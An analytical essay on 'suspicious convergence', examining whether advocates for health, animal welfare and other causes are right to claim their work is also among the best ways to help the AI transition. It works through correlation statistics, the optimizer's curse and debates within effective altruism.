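# Suspicious convergence: when advocates say their cause also helps AI go well

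## What is suspicious convergence, and why is the charge made about AI?

Suspicious convergence is the claim that what someone already favoured for one aim is also best for a different aim, when this is unlikely to happen by chance and bias makes it easy to believe. The idea comes from *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), an essay by Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in the effective altruism movement. In its invented opening example, Oliver argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

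Even when two aims tend to go together, the best option for one is seldom the best for the other. Oliver could be right, since opera gives people pleasure and pleasure is part of welfare. But welfare also depends on malaria, hunger and much else, so it would be odd if the best donation for the arts were also the best for welfare.

In the essay's title, "surprising" refers to how unlikely the convergence is, and "suspicious" refers to Oliver's motives for claiming it. Suppose an accountant with no interest in music had compared a thousand charities by their effect on welfare, and the opera had come first. That result would be just as surprising, and somebody should check the calculations, but there would be little reason to doubt the accountant's motives. Oliver, however, loved the opera before Eleanor mentioned welfare, and that explains his second claim at least as well as any fact about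 welfare does.

Lewis was writing for people in effective altruism, a movement, named in 2011, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. According to the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, donors have since committed billions of dollars to the movement's causes and organisations, and it was first known for promoting charities in global health and development. Its members divide charitable and policy work into broad cause areas, such as global health or farm animal welfare, and argue about which area deserves the next dollar. Someone asking them to fund opera would therefore have to show that it does more good than the alternatives, whereas at an ordinary fundraiser it would be enough to show that opera is worth having.

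### The examples from 2016

By the time of the essay, many in the movement had heard an argument that could change all their priorities. Far more people may live in the centuries ahead than are alive now, so the effects of present choices on the far future might outweigh all their other effects. Lewis gave five examples of people whose conclusions had changed suspiciously little despite new considerations of this kind.

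His first example was about careers. People choose a job for ordinary reasons, come to accept effective altruism, and then conclude that the job they already have is the best one for them. In the next two, some advocates of animal welfare charities and some advocates of global poverty charities granted that the far future matters overwhelmingly, but still held that their own charities were the best place to give. Both groups argued that the benefits are solid, that the flow-through effects (the indirect, later consequences of doing good now) are positive, and that work aimed directly at the far future is speculative. The fourth was about enthusiasts for anti-ageing research or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), who hoped to live longer themselves and concluded that their interest was also one of the best-value charitable causes. The last was the claim that a vegan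 diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste.

In all of these cases, someone has a commitment and then learns something that ought to bear heavily on it. They keep the commitment and find new arguments for it.

Lewis exempted people who stick with their cause because they reject the new consideration or think something else outweighs it. They do not claim that the same cause is best on both the original grounds and the new ones. For example, a donor may hold that morality concerns benefits to particular people, and that bringing extra people into existence in the far future does not count as such a benefit. That donor can pay for malaria nets without making any claim about the far future. Another donor may give great weight to moral agreement, and notice that nearly everyone approves of stopping tropical diseases while far fewer people see the point of research into the risks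 of AI.

Lewis wrote near the end of the essay, "I come before you a sinner too." He had made this kind of argument in favor of work on global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was really based on the merits. He was also reluctant to accuse anyone by name. The essay describes a mistake that intelligent people, including Lewis, make in good faith, so saying that a claim fits the pattern does not accuse anyone of lying.

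He also admitted that he could find no good example among people who worked on the far future, and thought his own bias might be the reason. In the comments under *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and AI, a reader soon offered the forum itself as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky had started it partly to persuade people that research on safe AI was the best possible use of resources, and much of the reasoning there seemed to reach that conclusion wherever it started. The reader did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and another commenter added that a conclusion can be suspicious without being wrong.

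### How AI became the yardstick

The two charity examples fairly describe claims that people make today if "the far future" is replaced with "the AI transition", the period in which AI becomes able to do most human work and society adjusts to it. Advocates for animals and for the global poor once had to explain how their work affected distant centuries, but now their colleagues and donors ask how it affects the next ten years or so.

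The clearest statement of the new test is 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The organisation had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while continuing to cover many others. In April 2025 it decided to put its effort behind the ranking. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms were not yet in place, so there was still time to influence them. And it lacked the staff to cover AI well and everything else besides. (The announcement at first spoke of AGI by 2030. A later revision put more probability on the years from 2030 to 2035 than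 on an earlier date, with neither period getting a majority.)

From then on, the staff would ask of a possible topic "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Whether the topic was about AI would not settle the matter. Anyone with a plausible chain of causes can try to pass this test, so it invites the kind of argument that Oliver made. A test of how closely work relates to AI would have excluded malaria nets and cage-free egg campaigns at once. The answer matters because 80,000 Hours also said that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs. It called the change a bet, and it did not think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

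A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* summarized the underlying reasoning: AI is a big deal, so work that makes it go better should come first. This requires only that AI matter more than other causes, so other work can still be useful.

A broader version appears in William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, sees AI as a set of predictions about the world that bear on most things anyone might care about, and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as one cause area among others. He listed the movement's current causes as global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta" work on the movement itself, then sketched a list of sixteen that still includes global health and factory farming. Most of the additions concern AI, including the character that AI systems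 should have, their possible welfare and rights, AI-assisted coups and mass persuasion.

In a reply to a reader, MacAskill said he expected the next two decades to bring more change than the last couple of centuries. He said it would be "very surprising" if the right priorities before that change were also the right ones during it. This is Lewis's reason for doubt, applied to one set of priorities across two periods rather than one option across two aims. Many in the movement had begun to describe it as "principles-first", meaning committed to a method rather than a fixed list of causes. MacAskill agreed with the description but feared that in practice it gave people an excuse to keep the causes they had always had. He also expected billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth had grown with the value of AI companies, a prospect that gives charities a financial reason to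 talk about AI.

Animal advocates have faced the question most directly. A 2026 post on LessWrong, *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, describes their growing interest in what superhuman AI would mean for animals. ("AI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AI will soon transform the world.) The post gives the best case it can find for AI work centred on animals, but still calls the arguments "pretty tenuous". It asks people who expect AI to be decisive but find themselves working on animals anyway to be very clear with themselves about why.

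In 2016, the defence of poverty and animal charities relied on how speculative direct efforts to help the far future were, and donors who wanted to fund such efforts had few options. AI safety now has its own institutions and training fellowships, and MacAskill reports starting pay of around a million dollars a year, counting equity, for some technical posts. The claim that there is nothing concrete to do is therefore a weaker excuse for supporting other causes than it was. But each new person tends to add less as the field grows more crowded, and MacAskill argues for this reason that people should look beyond technical safety work.

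### Benefit or priority, relabelling or redirection

"This work helps AI go well" can be a claim of benefit, that the work does some good for the AI transition, or a claim of priority, that it is among the best available ways to help. Lewis made much the same distinction in his example of the vegan. He objected to the claim that the diet is best in every respect. He would have found little to suspect if the vegan had said that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and for health, rather worse on taste, and still the right choice overall.

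The two claims need different evidence. Suppose a health charity says that a country with healthier citizens will cope better with the upheavals AI brings. To support this, the charity needs a plausible mechanism and some sign that the effect is more than trivial. If it then tells a donor who cares only about the AI transition to fund clinics, it also needs to compare clinics with everything else the donor could fund, including AI safety research. Almost any decent work can pass the first test, so passing it is little evidence of passing the second. Advocates go wrong when they prove the modest claim and then ask for money as if they had proved the ambitious one.

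80,000 Hours offers a small example of the modest claim made honestly. It went ahead with a general career guide despite its new focus, because the text was nearly finished and it had a contract with a publisher. It also thought the book would widen its audience and help readers think about impact, which would serve its new goals too. Because it was open about the other reasons, readers had little reason to think the guide was the best thing it could do about AI.

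The other distinction, between relabelling and redirection, concerns what people do. Relabelling means describing the same activities in new terms, while redirection means changing the activities to serve the new aim. A development charity that keeps its programmes but rewrites its annual report around "resilience to AI" has relabelled. If it moves staff to work on how the gains from AI could reach the global poor, a problem that MacAskill recommends to people in that field, it has redirected.

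Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* announces a redirection, in which the animal charity keeps its old aim but changes the means. It has set up a team to work on the values that AI systems hold, because it thinks these systems may soon run food production and medical research with little human oversight. Its central claim is that steering AI may be the most important way to help animals in the future, which is the reverse of Oliver's claim. It does not say that helping animals is the best way to make AI go well for everyone, so a donor with that wider aim would need a further argument.

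A group that leaves its programme unchanged and says only that the work also helps AI go well may be honest. If it says the same programme is now a top priority for AI, the claim is suspicious in the same way as Oliver's claim about the opera. A group that redirects its work deserves less suspicion, because giving up old projects is hard and people seldom do it just for appearances. But it can still pick the AI topic nearest its old interests and then claim that this topic matters most.

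### Four ways the pattern could arise

Claims of this kind may be common because many of them are true. AI will affect most of human life, so many older fields could matter for it, and people in a field sometimes notice a connection before outsiders do.

Advocates may also be rationalising. Someone who has spent fifteen years on a cause has strong reasons to want it to stay important, and can look for supporting arguments without noticing that they are neglecting the opposing ones. They believe that their cause helps AI go well, and would say so in private.

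A fundraiser may know quite well that their charity exists to treat parasites, and mention AI because the foundation they are pitching to asks about it. If this is the main cause of such claims, they should rise and fall with the amount of money funders direct toward AI.

The remaining possibility is a selection effect in who gets heard, which can occur without bias or salesmanship. Suppose a hundred people in global health each think hard about AI. Sixty see no strong connection and quietly carry on with their work. Thirty decide that AI matters more and leave for jobs in that field. Ten conclude that health work is itself crucial to the AI transition, and they write essays and speak at conferences. An audience that wants to hear about health and AI meets only those ten, and could easily think the whole profession had reached the same convenient conclusion.

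## How likely is it that the best work for one aim is also the best for AI?

Suppose a foundation has scored each of its hundred projects twice, once for how much it benefits health and once for how much it helps the AI transition. Nobody has such a list, and the AI scores would be very hard to produce, but imagining one lets us work through Lewis's doubt about Oliver and the opera with arithmetic.

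Each project can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its health score along the bottom and its AI score up the side. If the scores are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, which Lewis called no convergence. If one score exactly determines the other, the dots lie on a straight line, which he called strong convergence, and the best project for health is certain to be the best for AI. Most real cases fall in between. Under weak convergence, the dots form a tilted ellipse because projects that do well on one score tend to do well on the other, with many exceptions. Lewis thought any two of effective altruism's cause areas were related in this way, so that what is good for the global poor is broadly good for the far future too.

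The correlation, written r, measures how closely the dots follow a line. It is 0 for the cloud and 1 for the perfect line.

### A hundred projects

Both scores use a scale where the average project gets 0 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, counts as 1. If the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), about two thirds of projects fall between −1 and 1, and only two or three in a hundred get above 2. The best of a hundred such scores is about 2.5 on average. There is no exact formula for this average, but the writer Gwern gives it as 2.508 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

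The project with the highest health score, the favourite, has an expected AI score of r times 2.5, because r is the share of an advantage on one score that carries over, on average, to the other. If r is 0.5, that is 1.25. The highest AI score among the hundred projects averages 2.5, just as the highest health score does.

The favourite could still reach an AI score of 2.5 by luck. Its AI score varies around an expected 1.25 with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 when r is 0.5. A score of 2.5 is 1.44 standard deviations above the expected score, so the chance of reaching it is about 7%. With r at 0.9, the expected score rises to 2.25 and the chance to 28%. With no correlation, the chance is under 1%.

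A project can be the best for AI without scoring 2.5, because the top AI score in a batch of a hundred is below 2.5 slightly more than half the time. When those batches are included, the favourite is the best project for AI about 11% of the time if r is 0.5. According to Gwern's simulations, r has to be about 0.91 for the favourite to have an even chance of being the best for AI.

| Correlation | Favourite's expected AI score | Chance it scores above 2.5 | Chance it is the best for AI |
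|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 7% | about 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 28% | just under 50% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between health benefits and benefits for the AI transition, so the middle row is an illustration and not an estimate.

Lewis had explained in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart*, why the person who ranks highest on one trait often doesn't have the best outcome, even when that trait helps. He imagined that wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably close to average in conscientiousness, since ten people are too few to include many who are exceptional in a second way. Around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about a dozen of them are also at least two above average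 in conscientiousness. Those dozen have a combined score of at least five, compared with about four for the cleverest ten, so the richest person is probably not one of the cleverest ten, although intelligence always helps.

The foundation's top health project is in the same position as those ten people. It has one chance to do well on whatever else matters for AI, such as timing or influence over the people who build it, while each of the dozens of projects ranked slightly lower for health has its own chance.

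### What a miss costs

A gap of 1.25 standard deviations can mean a large loss, because the best options in charitable work can do many times as much good as the ordinary ones. A bell curve of scores does not show that. Suppose instead that a project's value is e raised to the power of its score, so that each extra standard deviation multiplies the value by about 2.7. A middling project is then worth 1, the favourite is typically worth e^1.25, or 3.5, and the best project for AI is typically worth e^2.5, or 12.2. A donor who cares only about AI and funds the favourite typically gets less than a third of the value of the best project.

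That factor depends on how unequal the projects are and how many there are to choose from. If each standard deviation multiplied the value by ten, the loss would be about 18-fold. With the original assumption about value but only ten projects, it would be a little over twofold. In all of these versions, the favourite still does several times as much for AI as a middling project does, and an advocate could truthfully say so.

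The size of the loss from choosing one aim's best project to serve the other is a better guide than the chance that the same project is best for both, as Gwern also points out. The statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that, for any correlation short of perfect, the chance that one item tops both lists falls towards 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. With a million items, that chance is close to zero even at a correlation of 0.95. So a critic who points out only that the best health project is unlikely to be the very best for AI has not shown much, because the same would be true of two almost identical aims if the list were long enough.

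A less strict measure is how highly the best work for the first aim ranks for AI. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) works out the theory of such rankings for small samples. In the example with r = 0.5, the best work for the first aim ranks about eighteenth out of a hundred for AI on average.

### What changes the odds

The same project is much more likely to be best for both aims when there are few options. With two projects and a correlation of 0.5, the better one for health is also the better one for AI two times out of three. Lewis gives the example of a world in which Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face. Nobody would be surprised if giving to the opera were better by every measure.

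The likelihood depends on the number of options, and people count options differently. Someone who compares global health, animal welfare and AI safety as whole fields has three options, so a correlation of a little over 0.4 between the two aims is enough for even odds that the same field is best for both. Someone who compares individual charities has hundreds of options, so it is less surprising for a broad field to be best for two aims than for a single charity to be. But a donor cannot fund "global health" in general and has to choose among the many options within it.

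A higher correlation also makes it more likely that the same work is best for both. The next section discusses reasons to think the correlation with AI is sometimes high.

Lewis added heavy tails to the list, a point he credited to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are fairly common, and Lewis thought that the ellipse might then sharpen to a point. Whether it does depends on where the extreme values come from. If one programme reaches a billion people and the others reach a few thousand each, it will probably win on almost any measure. But the extreme values may come from something that matters only for AI. A project from the middle of the health list might happen to win over the one official who decides how a country regulates AI, and it would then beat the favourite easily. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* who tried different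 distributions on a computer found that heavy tails made the leader on one measure a less reliable guide to the leader on another. (Raising e to the power of the score, as above, gives the values a heavy tail without changing any project's rank. It makes a miss more expensive and leaves the odds alone.)

Trade-offs at the extremes make it less likely that the best work for one aim is also the best for AI. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one or the other, so among them the relationship can reverse. Charities specialise too. A malaria programme that has spent years cutting the cost of each net has probably given up anything that didn't help it deliver nets, including things that would have been useful for AI.

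### The vegan diet

The best objection to this reasoning came from a reader of Lewis's 2016 essay, who took up his example of the vegan who calls the diet best on every count. Lewis had reasoned about single points on the plot, but the reader pointed out that "vegan diets" is a large set of points. If two measures are correlated, the options that are great on one will largely overlap with those that are great on the other. A set like vegan diets can then contain the best option for each measure even if no single diet is best on both. One vegan diet might be the best for the environment and a quite different one the tastiest.

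Lewis agreed that his example did not follow neatly from his argument. If people compare only a few broad kinds of diet, it is not very surprising that one kind often comes out best, and a kind that includes many diets has an advantage. He still found the claim a bit surprising, because far more possible diets include some animal products than include none. If the vegan minority comes out best on several unrelated measures, that needs an explanation. Two measures did not trouble him much, but each further one did. He thought that the diet with the lowest environmental impact might include some animal products, that the healthiest diet was more likely to, and that the tastiest almost certainly would.

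Another reader partly remembered an argument that several of the diet's advantages have the same cause. Animals use much of the energy in their feed to move and think, so raising them for meat takes more land and water than growing plants, and causes more emissions. They also evolved to avoid being eaten, so they suffer when people farm them. If that is right, the diet's advantages for animals and for the environment count as one coincidence, not two. The argument does not explain why the diet would also have advantages for health or taste.

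The reader's objection is strong in the case of the hundred projects. If r is 0.5, there is a nearly even chance that the ten best projects for health include the best one for AI, compared with 11% for the top health project alone. It is therefore reasonable to say that the best thing anyone could do for AI may be somewhere in global health. But a donor still wouldn't know which of the ten to fund, and their average AI score is only about 0.9.

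### Scores that nobody knows

So far we have assumed that the foundation knows the true scores, but in practice it has only estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average out to zero). An option comes top partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be favourable.

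If three options are all worth exactly nothing, and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, all of it error. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on which one ranks first, but it shrinks slowly. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate still exceeds that option's true value by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22 for that case, but a reader found a mistake in their simulation. Their published correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) gives larger overestimates throughout most of the range.

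The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate is not necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, that option is still the best choice, and the mistake is to expect it to do as well as estimated. The problem is worse when some estimates are more uncertain than others, because a project with very uncertain effects can more easily be overestimated by a large amount. A trial can measure how many children a net programme saves but not how the programme changes the course of AI, so a claim about its effect on AI can be far too high without anyone noticing.

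An advocate working alone can make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks of twenty ways her health programme might affect AI, makes a rough but honest estimate of each effect, and presents the largest. If none of the twenty has any effect, and her errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate she presents will still average about 1.9.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommended moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving the less reliable ones further. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves and the prior expectation is zero, the foundation should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + k²), where k is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true values. It would keep 80% of an estimate if the errors were half as spread out as the true values, and 20% if they were twice as spread out, which would reduce an estimated AI score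 of 2.5 to 0.5. It is hard to know k, since nobody ever sees the true values.

Noise of this kind also gives the advocates their best defence, which Lewis himself put in a footnote. If direct estimates of a project's effect on AI are bad enough, its health score may be a better guide. If the errors in the AI estimates have twice the standard deviation of the true AI scores, the project with the highest estimate has an expected true AI score of about 1.1. The best health project has an expected AI score of 1.25, if r is 0.5 and the foundation knows the health scores accurately. A foundation that cared only about AI would therefore do slightly better by ignoring its AI estimates and funding the best health project. It would do better still, at about 1.5, by combining the AI estimates with the health scores.

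That is a serious argument for people who distrust speculation about AI. But advocates for animals or for better government can make it too, so the health advocate needs to show that health is a better stand-in for AI benefits than those causes are. Lewis found that people hardly ever made this comparison, and that those who thought poverty relief was the best stand-in had almost all been committed to poverty relief already. He also noticed that advocates usually kept the same list of recommended charities after the effect on the far future became their main reason for helping animals. The list should have changed, because that reason favors the animal projects that do the most to produce that effect.

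### Climate and clean air

Limiting climate change and reducing air pollution are a good real example, because researchers can quantify both. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles that kill people. Closing a coal plant helps with both, so the two aims are correlated.

*Optimizing Emissions Reductions from the U.S. Power Sector for Climate and Health* (Sergi, Adams and colleagues, 2020) models two plans for cutting carbon dioxide from American power plants by 30%. The first chose which plants to replace based only on climate benefits and costs, while the second also counted deaths from air pollution. The climate-only plan produced health benefits worth $21–68 billion a year, more than its $17 billion in climate benefits. Planning for both added $9–36 billion in health benefits and raised annual costs from $14 billion to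 $15–16 billion.

The climate-only plan, which ignored health, delivered about two thirds of the joint plan's health benefit. The plans closed different plants because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while sulphur does most harm when emitted upwind of a crowded city. The joint plan closed more coal plants in the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic, and the climate-only plan closed more in the West and Southwest. Both plans also had to meet the same carbon target. A government that cared only about clean air could have fitted scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's smoke but leave nearly all the carbon dioxide.

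Sometimes one aim works directly against the other. East Asia, mainly China, has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by around 75% since the early 2010s to clean its air. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, so they had been offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, ran eight climate models ten times each and found that a cut of this size adds about 0.07 ± 0.05 °C to global temperatures. One of the eight models showed a slight cooling, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they judged it large enough to be a main driver of the faster warming since 2010.

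Under a rule named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. The power plants fit this rule well, since how much carbon to cut is one instrument and where to cut it is another. A reader of Lewis's essay applied the rule to foreign aid. He thought rich countries that want less poverty and less warming could do better with two separate budgets than with projects that serve both aims. One budget would fund growth, even if it sometimes paid for gas power, and the other would pay countries to protect their forests.

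Donors who care about both health and AI can split their money between the best project for each, or look for one project that does well on the two combined, as Sergi and colleagues did. Neither approach helps an advocate persuade a donor interested only in AI that a health project should come first.

With a hundred projects and r at 0.5, the donor's favourite has about a 92% chance of being better for AI than the average project before anyone has argued for it, so a claim that it helps AI is unsurprising. The chance that it is the best project for AI is 11%. Raising that to 50% takes evidence that is about eight times as likely to turn up if the favourite is the best as if it isn't. An essay on how health work helps AI is much weaker evidence, because a capable advocate could write one in either case. A comparison with the other ninety-nine projects by someone with no stake in the result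 might be strong enough.

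## When does AI make older work more valuable?

The scores in the last section stayed fixed, but advanced AI can change how much good a project does. Suppose a health project would do 100 units of good in a world without advanced AI. AI undercuts the project if it lowers that figure, for example by producing a vaccine that leaves the project's clinics with little to treat. AI amplifies the project if it raises the figure. Work on AI outweighs the project if the same money would do more good when spent on that work, say 1,000 units, even if the health project still does its full 100.

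In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, published a long reply to the charge of undercutting. They had heard people in other fields doubt their own projects because of AI, and potential funders had expressed similar doubts.

### Three ways AI could make other causes useless

Optimists think AI will solve the problems that other causes work on. The 2025 forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* states this argument in its title. If an aligned superintelligence is going to wipe out malaria, there seems little point in paying for mosquito nets now.

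One reply is that the good done in the meantime still counts. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a net lasts only about three years, so a donor should hesitate only if AI is likely to make nets pointless within that time. Clatterbuck and the co-author also argued that many problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. For example, excellent HIV treatments already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure for delivering them.

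They suggested checking whether a project needs scientific, economic, cultural or political progress. The more kinds it needs, and the more independent these are, the less likely AI is to complete it alone. This reply is weakest for research. They granted that AI could eventually take over much fact-gathering, and AI has become far better at research since they wrote.

They also argued that if AI will solve everything, it will solve the problems of AI too, so AI safety work would be equally pointless. This reply is less convincing, because the optimists' argument assumes a well-behaved AI, which somebody has to build first.

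Pessimists reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that if AI kills everyone, nothing else will have mattered. But a nuclear war could also make most other work pointless, and few people think everyone should drop their other work to prevent one. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons. Even at 1 in 10, other work keeps about nine tenths of its expected value. Some of it would gain value, because a disaster might leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship that earlier political work could have prevented.

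So a 10% risk hardly weakens the case for health or animal projects. But it is also a very strong reason to work on AI safety, and the reply doesn't show that those projects can compete with AI safety work.

Others argue that AI will change laws, prices and politics so much that charities should save their money and make new plans afterwards. Clatterbuck and a co-author answered that a field that stops work loses its experts, and that some knowledge will stay useful, such as whether chickens can suffer. Plans for AI itself may go out of date just as quickly. They added that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a cause, the possible benefits and harms may cancel out, though this works only if the two are about equally likely and equally large.

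All three arguments treat the arrival of AI as a single event that everything later depends on. The essay warns against this by citing Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered in a world with nuclear bombs.

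The essay also claims that work in other fields can help AI go well. For example, disease surveillance and international agreements developed for pandemics might be useful in an AI crisis. In a footnote, the authors considered whether this was suspicious convergence. They decided it was not very suspicious, because the causal links were plausible and they were not claiming that such work was the most effective way to help. They also did not ask for the money that this stronger claim would justify.

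### Outweighed without being undercut

The main objection in the comments was that the essay answers the wrong argument. The commenter agreed that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as it did before, but said the usual case for putting AI first is that AI work is even more valuable.

Clatterbuck replied that the two authors had chosen a narrower question to keep it manageable, and doubted that AI always outweighs other projects and never undercuts them. The commenter had not said "never". Their argument needed only the claim that AI work outweighs nearly everything else, and they thought the essay gave no strong reason to doubt it. They asked whether Clatterbuck thought AI mattered less than people supposed, or that AI made the other work more valuable. They were sceptical of the second answer, because a project that looked great before anyone considered AI will seldom look much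 better afterwards.

Clatterbuck thought that some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI would not make much difference, and that other projects would probably gain from AI.

For a donor, the commenter's argument is stronger. A donor has to compare the gains from other causes with the gains from AI projects, and the essay says it does not make that comparison.

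Undercutting can still change which of two options is better when they are close. Suppose a health project does 100 units of good and an AI project does 60. If AI removes 70% of the health project's value, the health project does only 30 units of good, less than the AI project. Another commenter proposed a rule of this kind, in which AI cuts the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%. Clatterbuck did not want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one, because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes, and either could make working on it more valuable.

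One commenter raised a further objection, to the whole list of causes. The commenter agreed that there was far more to do than technical safety and AI governance, but feared that people would make small changes to their existing work and then stop, because they would ask whether AI had made that work useless when they should ask whether they could do substantially more good elsewhere. The commenter wrote that it would be "pretty surprising" if the most important causes were much the same whether or not advanced AI was coming soon.

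Clatterbuck accepted the risk and said that a full study of which causes remain important if AI comes soon would be a good project for the very near future. The essay's arguments cannot replace that study, because they are about whether a cause keeps its value. Even a convincing mechanism that raises the value of some older work will apply to particular projects, and it would be a coincidence if those were the ones already ranked highest.

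### When one barrier falls

Clatterbuck's clearest example of amplification is control over the materials needed for biological weapons. An attacker needs both knowledge and materials. As long as knowledge is the main obstacle, stricter control of materials is valuable, but not exceptionally so, because few people could use the materials anyway. If AI supplies the knowledge, controlling the materials becomes much more important.

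Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose ten people will try to carry out an attack over some period. Each has a 50% chance of getting the materials, and stricter controls would reduce that to 25%. AI raises each person's chance of having the knowledge from 2% to 40%. If the two chances are independent, the expected number of attacks is the number of people multiplied by both chances.

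| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the knowledge | 2% | 40% |
| Expected attacks with existing controls | 0.1 | 2 |
| Expected attacks with stricter controls | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attacks that stricter controls prevent | 0.05 | 1 |

The stricter controls have not changed, but they now prevent 20 times as many attacks because the knowledge has become 20 times as common among would-be attackers. If half of them had already had the knowledge, AI could at most have doubled the value of the controls. An advocate who makes this argument therefore has to show that the barrier AI removes used to stop nearly everyone.

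The remaining barrier also has to keep working when attackers use AI. AI might help them get around the controls, so that the controls reduce their chance of getting materials only from 50% to 45%. The controls would then prevent 0.2 attacks, which is four times as many as before AI but a fifth of the figure in the table.

Work that AI makes more valuable can still do less good than an alternative. Suppose AI companies could stop their systems from giving dangerous help, which would return the chance of having the knowledge to 2%. With the existing controls on materials, that would prevent 1.9 attacks, nearly twice as many as the stricter controls would. If the companies' safeguards worked, the stricter controls would go back to preventing only 0.05 attacks. The stricter controls are therefore worth most to someone who doubts that the safeguards will work.

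In this example, AI turns a middling project into a very good one, which changes the ranking within the field. Someone who has thought about AI's effect on biological risk should therefore favour somewhat different projects than before. If they favour exactly the same ones, that effect probably had little influence on their choices.

Clatterbuck also said that if AI made factory farming more efficient and harmful through a particular technology, efforts to ban that technology would look much better than they do now.

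### Higher stakes and evenly matched opponents

AI might also make today's decisions about laws and values matter much more, if the people who control powerful AI can keep them in place for a very long time. A reform that would have lasted a generation might then last for centuries.

However, the reform has to be in place before AI arrives. Suppose it would do 100 units of good without AI, 300 if it is in place when AI arrives, and none if AI arrives first. With a 60% chance of finishing in time, it is worth 180 units. With a 30% chance, it is worth 90, which is less than it would be worth without AI, even though success would do three times as much good. AI makes the reform more valuable only if the chance of finishing in time is above one in three.

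Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, recommends a similar calculation for AI work itself. The calculation combines how likely AI is to arrive at each possible date with how much a given strategy could achieve if it arrived then. Slow work can do well by this measure, but its advocates need to say how long it takes and when they expect AI to arrive.

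The essay's remaining mechanism applies to conflicts where both sides gain from AI. No industry will use AI to defend malaria, so AI will probably just help fight it. But AI can help citizens deliberate and also help a dictator stay in power. Clatterbuck and a co-author concluded that human work would be important in determining which side gains more.

This shows that AI will not settle such conflicts by itself, but it does not show that human work becomes more valuable. Suppose two campaigns each put in 100 units of effort, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A volunteer who adds one unit to a side raises its chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. If AI doubles everyone's output, including the volunteer's, the gain is the same. If AI doubles everyone's output except the volunteer's, the gain is half as large. The volunteer's work becomes more valuable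 only if something else changes, such as how much depends on who wins.

### MacAskill's longer list

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, posted in October 2025, lists sixteen causes as one answer to the question about the whole list. He also suggested that about 15% of effective altruists work mainly outside the established causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that about half of the movement's online debate be about the transition to a world with AGI.

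Most of the eleven additions are new or very small fields, such as the rights of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and space governance. Only a few continue older work, most clearly preserving democracy. The proposal therefore gives little support to people who want to continue their current work. It fits the objection about the whole list better, since taking AI seriously tripled the number of causes. MacAskill did not rank them, so global health and factory farming stay on the list but may not keep their old priority.

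Ord defended the wider list with arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it does not, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's potential in some other way. The chance of a very good future is then 1%. Completely removing either danger raises it to 10%, while halving both raises it to about 30%. MacAskill gave an example in which a takeover is still 90% likely but the other problems would destroy only half of the remaining value. In that case, ending the risk of takeover raises the expected value of the future to 50% of its potential, compared with 41% for halving both problems. He still favoured a mixed approach, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

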